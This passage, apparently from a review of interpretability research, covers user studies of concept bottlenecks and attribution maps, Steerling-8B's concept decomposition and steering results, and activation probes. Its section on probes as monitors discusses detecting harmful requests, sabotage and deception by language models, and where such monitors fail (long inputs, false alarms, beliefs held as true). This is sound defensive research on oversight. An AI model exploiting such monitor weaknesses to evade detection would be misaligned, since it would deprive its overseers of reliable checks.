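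Even the 86 per cent is below the 100 per cent that a program correcting every concept would reach, since the label predictor identified all 59 test birds from the true concept values. Some of the gap may come from the concept names. The encoder learned from labels for "brown crown" and "buff nape", but participants saw these concepts as "crested head" and "warm-coloured eyebrow". If a Savannah sparrow had a brown crown but no visible crest, a user who switched off "crested head" would remove evidence for the right species.

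Neither study found a significant difference in overall trust between the supported groups. People who had edited concepts agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice, but this comparison has the same self-selection problem. Participants with editable bird concepts were more confident in their answers than those without support.

### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

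Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, report two smaller studies. In one, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a bottleneck whose concepts included the total of the player's cards. They were split into eight groups of 13. Half the groups used a model that was 98.9 per cent accurate in testing, and the other half used one that was 81.3 per cent accurate.

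Players who saw only the suggested move chose the best move 84.6 per cent of the time with the better model and 78.1 per cent with the worse one. Adding concepts raised these figures to 91.0 and 81.4 per cent, a significant improvement in a one-tailed test (p = 0.042), which checks for a difference in only one direction. Letting players change the concepts brought no significant further gain, and only 23 of the 52 players with this option used it.

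The other study asked 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology to diagnose skin lesions from photographs. All of them could see and change concepts, and half also saw saliency maps. The doctors with maps were 81.7 per cent accurate and those without were 75.0 per cent accurate, but with six people in each group the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). No group worked without concepts, so the study can't show whether the concepts helped.

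When the doctors changed concepts, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6 per cent of the time, compared with 81.8 per cent when they did not. The model was right on 70 per cent of the photographs, so Furby and colleagues suggest that editing helped the doctors to trust it about as much as its accuracy warranted. But agreeing with a model 70 per cent of the time is useful only if the doctors disagree with it when it is wrong. There is little sign that they did, since the doctors who edited concepts were 78.6 per cent accurate and the others 78.0 per cent.

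These studies also had participants correct the concept values. Their changes often made the values more accurate without improving the model's prediction. Furby and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the concepts people chose to change and those the model relied on. Participants typically changed only two or three concepts per case, so the results do not show what a full set of human corrections would achieve. Bogani and colleagues note that the interface used sliders for properties that are either present or absent, which may have confused people.

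### How many concepts people can use

Both of these interfaces limited the number of concepts people had to read at once, partly because of a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues. They asked 125 people to mark which concepts from a list of 8, 16 or 32 were present in photographs of scenes. Their interface calculated a score for each of four classes from these answers, and participants then guessed which class the model had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

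| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Present concepts recognised | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | Not applicable | 60.0% |

For the groups with concepts, the last column gives the accuracy of the class with the highest score. The researchers used only photographs on which the true concepts gave the model's class the highest score, so someone who recognised every concept correctly would have reached 100 per cent. The shortfall comes from mistakes in recognising concepts. An explanation can be arithmetically exact and still fail because people do not see the same concepts in the picture.

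The researchers also asked participants to weigh simplicity against how often an explanation matched the model. Eighty-two per cent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 per cent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, although recognition had already worsened at 16. The participants had little experience of machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list. The usual CUB bottleneck has 112 concepts, which is over the limit. A label-free model with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class is close to the limit if the interface shows one class at a time.

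### Judging predictions from heat maps

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies of 50 people each. The studies tested Grad-CAM, which explains an ordinary network, and three networks with built-in explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image and shows it as a heat map. ProtoPNet compares parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs, and ProtoTree makes similar comparisons along the branches of a decision tree.

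In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species, without the species' names, and tried to choose the correct one. Random guesses would be correct 25 per cent of the time. The table shows the results for bird photographs.

| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species chosen when the model was right | Correct species chosen when the model was wrong |
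|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | Not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | Not tested |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. However, nobody judged the predictions without an explanation, so the study does not show how much of the trust came from the explanations.

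The results suggest that Grad-CAM maps are better at showing which species the model chose than whether that choice is right. When the model was wrong, participants identified its choice 53.6 per cent of the time but found the correct species about as often as they would have by guessing. Participants identified BagNet's choice only 50.4 per cent of the time when it was right and 30.0 per cent when it was wrong, even though BagNet always predicts the species with the most strongly coloured map, which should have made its choice easy to identify.

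*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the strength of each match from participants and grouped the stored image parts by species, which the models do not do. The poor results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree may therefore be partly due to the display. The objection does not apply to Grad-CAM.

Participants liked having explanations anyway. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk setting, or 10.9 points in a high-risk one. Their willingness to give up accuracy is a poor measure of how much the explanations helped them.

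### Learning to predict a model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether attribution maps teach people how a model behaves. Their 1,150 participants studied photographs with the model's predictions, and most also saw attribution maps. They then predicted the model's output on new photographs without maps, because a map might give away the answer. Each person completed three rounds, each with five training photographs and seven test photographs.

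In the first of three tasks, the model distinguished huskies from wolves partly by the background. In the second, it separated two plant families by their leaves. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, with half the examples misclassified. One control group saw maps of visually striking regions, made without the model. The table gives the percentage of outputs that participants predicted correctly in the final round.

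| Map shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Map made without the model | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |

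Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped with the leaves, and none of the methods helped with the foxes. Only SmoothGrad helped on two tasks, although its maps had not helped people reject a faulty classifier in the planted-shortcut study. Predicting a model's output is a different test from deciding whether to recommend it. Snow behind a wolf is also easy to recognise once a map highlights it.

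*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that presents the same experiment, suggests that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The maps made without the model lowered scores for the dogs and foxes, but scores for the leaves were slightly higher with them.

Colin and colleagues also compared the methods' usefulness with a standard measure of faithfulness, which removes the highest-scoring pixels and records how far the model's output falls. More faithful maps were no more useful, and may have been slightly less so. The researchers suspect that the maps failed on the foxes because they show which regions influenced the model but not which features of those regions mattered. A highlighted ear could mean that the model responded to the ear's shape, size or colour. Consistent with this, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The pattern comes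 from only three tasks, which also differ in other ways, but it fits Rudin's objection to heat maps and gives a reason to expect concepts to help.

### Concepts against maps

None of these studies compares people given a bottleneck's concepts with people given attribution maps on the same decision task, so they cannot show which helps people more. Furby and colleagues come closest, but they added maps to concepts and never showed maps alone. Separate groups saw TCAV results and SmoothGrad maps in the planted-shortcut study, but TCAV describes a whole class of images rather than a single prediction.

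Accuracy figures can't safely be compared across studies, because the tasks and the chances of guessing correctly differ. An accuracy of 83 per cent for choosing between two sparrows, for example, isn't comparable with one of 71 per cent for choosing among four unnamed species. In the earlier comparisons that Furby and colleagues review, people preferred concept explanations in some studies but not in others, and these explanations did comparatively badly at helping people find biases and predict a model's output.

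*Visual-TCAV* (2024) uses the language model GPT-5, rather than people, to compare its concept explanations with Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. When asked which of two features a classifier had relied on more, GPT-5 was more often right with the concept explanations. The paper notes that the researchers who developed TCAV had also found, in an earlier experiment with people, that saliency maps alone could mislead. GPT-5 may not read a heat map as a person would, so its answers can't replace a study of people.

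Other recent studies test whether people understand an explanation. Participants in *VisionLogic* (2025) studied explanations and then tried to predict a model's output, as in Colin and colleagues' experiment. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidates and described the concepts in one or two words. If many people independently write "stripes", the concept is easy to recognise, but this doesn't show that the model used stripes or that seeing them improves anyone's decisions.

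### Why probes are different

Researchers have seldom tested probes in user studies because they use probes to study the network itself. A result such as "a probe detects striped chests from the eighth layer with 90 per cent accuracy" describes the network's hidden states over many photographs, so it doesn't help a birdwatcher decide whether to accept the prediction for one bird.

In a fairer test, researchers who use probes would examine probe results for networks whose workings are already known and judge whether each network uses the probed property. Comparing their accuracy with and without control tasks would show whether control tasks prevent mistaken conclusions in practice.

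A probe can also mark a concept, such as a striped chest, as present in a single photograph. Participants in Bogani and colleagues' study saw very similar information in the model's six concept readings, but those who corrected a reading could also see whether the model's answer changed.

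## Evidence from large language models

A bottleneck that distinguishes two kinds of sparrow needs only the properties that differ between them. A language model has no such fixed task, since it continues recipes, contracts and computer programs, and at every position it must predict one of tens of thousands of tokens. If the text so far is "The capital of France is", concepts such as "European geography" make "Paris" more likely than "banana", but they favour "Lyon" just as much. A list of concepts that could separate every possible next word would need almost as much detail as the text itself, too much for anyone to read. Concept completeness is therefore unattainable, and a bottleneck that writes fluent text almost certainly needs a side channel.

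### Early bottlenecks for text

Researchers first built text bottlenecks for classification, where the task is fixed. Text Bottleneck Models use GPT-4 to identify which concepts a text contains, then fit a linear predictor to the answers. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun and colleagues argue that repeated calls to GPT-4 limited this method to samples of 250 texts. They label concepts without such calls, and they believe their bottleneck is the first to handle large text datasets and text generation. Their concept lists are specific to particular datasets, so the list for a collection of news articles covers categories such as world, sport, business and technology news. This list may help a user request a sports story, but it can't explain why the model chose one verb over another.

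*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) applies concept bottlenecks to proteins, which a language model can write as sequences of amino acids. Changing a concept value affects the whole sequence, while the model still chooses each amino acid. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) learns unnamed concepts at several layers of a text classifier instead of using a list of concepts. This avoids labelling, but someone still has to find out what the concepts represent.

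### How Steerling-8B divides a prediction

Guide Labs went much further with Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion weights and over 33,000 labelled concepts. The company released it in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues published a technical report in June. Most language models generate text from left to right, but Steerling is a diffusion model. It fills in a block of 64 masked positions, starting where its predictions are most confident, and then moves to the next block.

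Its transformer computes a hidden state h for each position, as usual. A concept module then splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + r

Every concept has its own learned vector and, at each position, a value between 0 and 1. The vector k is the sum of the named concepts' vectors, each multiplied by its value. The vector u is the same sum for about 101,000 unnamed concepts, which the model develops during training. The residual r is whatever remains. In the later stages of training, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to these sums at any position.

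Since the model computes the logit of a token y by multiplying h by that token's weights W_y, the logit splits in the same way:

ℓ_y = k · W_y + u · W_y + r · W_y

If the named concepts contribute 1.2 to the logit of "sparrow", the unnamed concepts 2.0 and the residual 0.4, the logit is 3.6. The 1.2 divides further, perhaps into 0.9 from "birdwatching" and 0.3 from "field guides".

The sum is exact only because Madsen and colleagues define r as h − k − u, so the three parts add up to h whatever k and u contain. If all the concept vectors were replaced with random ones, the residual would make up the difference and every logit would stay the same. The label predictor in the sparrow bottleneck receives only six ratings, whereas Steerling's last layer receives the entire hidden state. The sum is informative only if the residual is small and the concepts match their names, and both depend on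 training.

As in other linear bottlenecks, changing a concept's value has an exact effect on the logit, but only if the residual keeps its old value. Otherwise the new residual would cancel the change.

During training, one loss rewards correct text and another rewards concept values that match the labels. A third trains the unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones leave out, and a fourth penalises overlap between named and unnamed concepts. The researchers also apply dropout to the residual so that the model can't rely on it fully. To limit leakage, they often pass the labelled concepts to the last layer instead of the predicted ones, which is a partial form of independent training.

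A test on a smaller model shows why this substitution matters. When the researchers phased it out completely during pretraining, the model's language scores did not change. But when another language model rated how well the words that each concept promotes fit the concept's name, the average was about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. Without the labels, training for better text evidently made the concepts match their names less closely.

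### Labels for a trillion tokens

Guide Labs derived the concept list from text rather than from experts. A language model wrote about 500 million tags for 44 million short passages. Guide Labs grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, merged duplicates and had a language model name the remaining groups. It then trained an annotator to label about 11 billion passages.

The names make sense to people. Eight people saw lists of words typical of 34 concepts and rated how well several names fitted each list. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names of different concepts with similar labels. These ratings are good evidence that the names describe the word lists, but they do not show that the annotator applies the names correctly. A language model rated the annotator's labels on passages held out of the annotator's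 training. The labels averaged 2.94, where 2 means that a concept is weakly present and 3 that it is moderately present, so many labels describe a side issue in the passage.

Each label also covers a whole passage, without marking the words that express the concept. Steerling's training uses the probability that a concept occurs at least once, which is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that it is absent at each position. If the probabilities that the concept is present at three positions are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training rewards a high probability anywhere in the passage, even on the wrong word, so Guide Labs adds up each concept's contributions over a passage when it explains an output.

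Steerling's concept loss of 0.002 is an average over 33,732 labels, nearly all of which are absent from any one passage. If ten labels applied to a passage, a model that ignored the text and gave every label the same probability, 10 in 33,732, would have a loss of 0.0027. The loss alone is therefore a poor measure of how well Steerling detects the concepts that are present.

### How much of the prediction has a name

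Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each prediction goes through the concepts, a quantity they call concept contribution:

(|k · W_y| + |u · W_y|) / (|k · W_y| + |u · W_y| + |r · W_y|)

The concepts' contribution was 0.876 after mid-training, a shorter second stage of training, and 0.893 after instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of instructions and good answers. These figures count both named and unnamed concepts. In the "sparrow" example, the contribution would be 3.2 / 3.6 = 0.89, although the named concepts supply only a third of the logit. The main results include no separate figure for the named share, which a user would most want to know.

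One of the small-scale experiments suggests that the unnamed concepts' share is substantial. When the researchers compressed the vectors of the unnamed concepts but not the named ones, concept contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80.

The formula also ignores signs. If the named concepts contribute 5 to the logit, the unnamed ones −4 and the residual 1, the concept contribution is 0.9, but removing the residual would halve the logit from 2 to 1.

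A test model with 1.5 billion weights scored about 36 per cent on HellaSwag when trained with a residual and 31 per cent when trained without one. HellaSwag tests choosing the right ending for a short text, and guessing gives 25 per cent. Guide Labs calls the residual a "small correction term" on its software page, but Madsen and colleagues kept it because the loss of capability without it was large and might grow with scale.

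Some unnamed concepts can still be understood. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) identifies some that respond to British spelling, typing errors, broken characters or the word for "you" in six languages. A model needs such distinctions to write well, and a list of topics would probably omit them. But the company identified these concepts after training, so its descriptions need the same checks as descriptions of a sparse autoencoder's values.

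Overlap between named and unnamed concepts is a greater problem for control, as with other side channels. On Guide Labs' measure, where lower is better, overlap fell from 1.907 to 1.546 in mid-training but rose to 2.863 after instruction tuning. The measure detects only linear relationships, so it could miss other kinds of duplication.

All these figures come from the company that built the model. Concept values enter the logit sum, so they have some effect by design. A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, suggests that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable without giving the concepts any causal effect on its decisions. Better questions are how large the effect is for the named concepts and whether their names describe it. Outsiders can investigate both in the released model, but the training experiments are harder to repeat because the February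 release did not include the training code.

### The cost in accuracy

The table gives average benchmark scores in per cent for Steerling and other open models of similar size, before and after instruction tuning. The two columns use different sets of benchmarks.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
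| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues call Steerling competitive because it comes within about 10 per cent of the other models' average before instruction tuning. They say that all of those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, though they also describe Steerling as ahead of models with comparable budgets. The claim is harder to defend after instruction tuning, when Steerling's gap to the average of the five models with scores for both stages grows from 5.7 points to 11.8, or about a quarter of their score. None of these models is close to the systems that leading AI companies now deploy.

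The table can't show how much of the gap the concepts caused, because the models also differ in their data and training. Some of Steerling's problems had other causes. Its training text contained little mathematics and code, and late in pretraining the researchers masked so much of the text that the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell. Mid-training raised that score by 17 points and the score on school mathematics problems from 14.0 to 44.4 per cent.

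A series of smaller models gives a fairer comparison. Guide Labs trained left-to-right and diffusion models on the same text, with and without the concept module, and measured how the error in predicting text fell as computation increased. The error fell slightly faster in the models with concepts. Madsen and colleagues do not attribute this to the concepts, because the module makes up 89 per cent of the weights in a model with ten million weights but only 4 per cent at Steerling's size, which put the smallest models at an unusual disadvantage. They conclude that the module imposes a small penalty that stays the same as models grow.

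That conclusion is plausible but depends on a long extrapolation. The largest run in the series used about 1/250 as much computation as Steerling. The fitted curve predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual figure was 2.72. This is reasonably close and shows that the error of a model with concepts is predictable, but it doesn't show that the concepts add little error at this size. Measuring the added error directly would require a model of the same size, trained on the same text without the module.

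The same experiments support the more surprising claim that models become more interpretable as they grow. With more computation, the models matched the concept labels better, separated named from unnamed concepts more cleanly, relied less on the residual and developed concept vectors that fitted their names better. These trends are encouraging, but the models may rely less on the residual only because the unnamed concepts now carry the information it used to carry.

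### Steering Steerling

Since the model uses a vector for each concept in every prediction, adding more of a concept's vector should make the model write about that concept. Guide Labs tested this on the pretrained model with 72 random concepts, using a version of the *AxBench* protocol that keeps the scores for the concept and for text quality but omits the score for following the instruction.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
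|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering the pretrained model produced more of the concept than prompting did, but worse text. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model was not trained with added concept vectors, so it had not learned to respond to them. The intervention therefore failed their validity condition, although the vector was part of the model's computation.

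The logit sum could not have predicted this, because it gives the effect of changing a concept's value just before the output. Steering instead adds the vector to the hidden states of earlier layers, and the remaining layers then transform it.

To fix the problem, the researchers labelled about 400 million tokens individually and added the matching concept vectors during four short phases of mid-training. One new loss rewarded the model for activating a concept wherever they added its vector, and another for giving more probability to words typical of that concept. In a trial run, these phases raised the steering score from 1.088 to 1.189 and left the benchmark scores almost unchanged.

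The final model scored 1.148, still slightly below the 1.156 from prompting before mid-training. The main results do not include a prompting test after mid-training, and mid-training may also have improved the model's response to prompts. Some of the gain in concept scores may also come from the typical words that the second loss favours.

The headline score is also more lenient than the one in *AxBench*, because Guide Labs averages each mark over all the texts before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one text gets 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and another gets 0 and 2. Both averages are 1, so the score is 1, although neither text succeeded. When Guide Labs scored each text separately, the final model's average was 0.963. The missing third mark is another reason not to compare these scores directly with those in *AxBench*.

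This test shows whether a user can change the subject of a text, but not whether correcting a mistaken concept turns a wrong answer into a right one, as it can for birdwatchers using a concept bottleneck. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) suggests that concept controls could replace thousands of safety training examples. Supporting this claim would require testing whether the model avoids harmful answers and still gives useful ones, including on requests that its developers did not foresee.

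### Probes as monitors

AI developers use probes to monitor for dangerous requests or behaviour. This does not require explaining the model, so it matters much less whether the model uses the information that the probe reads.

The main attraction of probes is that they need little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect harmful requests, such as attempts to use its Gemini models for cyberattacks. The model computes its hidden states anyway, so the only extra work is running the probe. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, a linear probe needs about 4,000 multiplications per token, whereas a separate monitoring model with a billion weights needs about a billion.

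In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), probes detected high-stakes interactions at least as accurately as small language models used as monitors, with orders of magnitude less computation. Combining the two usually worked best, with the probe checking every conversation and passing the suspicious ones to a language model. The only monitor that did not benefit was the one that used the most computation, a model with 70 billion weights.

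*Telling FIBS* (2026) used probes to detect sabotage and deception by language models. The probes outperformed every monitor that read only the model's actions, and they did not need access to its written reasoning. They also improved as the models became more capable. However, a deception probe cannot catch a false statement that the model represents as true, because the hidden states contain no deception to detect. The paper still recommends probes for any deployed model with dangerous abilities, such as strong hacking skills.

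A probe can outperform other monitors in these comparisons and still miss many dangerous cases. *Telling FIBS* acknowledges that false alarms are a further problem. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe detects 95 per cent of the harmful requests but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Among a million requests, it finds 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raises nearly 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one flagged request in a hundred is harmful, so a second monitor is necessary despite the probe's high detection rate.

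Probes also become unreliable when the data change. The Gemini researchers found that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones, which are common in real use. This may be partly because the scores of many tokens have to be combined. If 50 harmful tokens each score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.005 in one of 10,000. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but gives a long prompt more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one in 100,000 chance of triggering a false alarm, a prompt of 100,000 harmless tokens has a 63 per cent chance. People trying to evade a monitor can make it even less reliable.

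Steerling's named concepts could also serve as monitors, since the model computes their values for every token. Their labels include eight categories related to alignment. But a developer who discovers a new kind of misuse can train a probe for it on a finished model, whereas adding a named concept would mean extending Steerling's list and doing more training.

### Attribution and attention on long inputs

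Long inputs cause different problems for attention analysis. In a left-to-right model, a single head computes about five billion attention weights for a prompt of 100,000 tokens. The head's output also determines these weights less fully as the input grows. By Brunner and colleagues' count, if the head has 64-entry value vectors, its weights for this prompt could change in at least 99,935 independent directions without affecting its output at one position. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' learned weighting of heads is more promising for long prompts because it needs the computationally intensive deletions only during training.

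Occlusion would need 100,000 runs to score every token of a 100,000-token prompt separately. Dividing the prompt into 500 paragraphs reduces this to 500 runs. Occlusion can also miss redundant evidence, and long documents often state the same fact more than once.

Integrated gradients needs no more steps for a long prompt than for a short one, although each step must process the whole prompt. Guide Labs uses it to explain Steerling's outputs, with the mask as the baseline. In training, each position contains either the mask or a real token, never a mixture such as 40 per cent mask and 60 per cent "sparrow". Only the two ends of the path from the mask to the real token are therefore states that the model encountered in training, although Madsen and colleagues argue that the whole path is. As a result, the gradients along the path partly reflect the model's response to unfamiliar inputs. Madsen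 and colleagues formally define input attribution as the change in the logit when the mask replaces a token. Measuring this directly avoids the problem but needs a separate run for every token.
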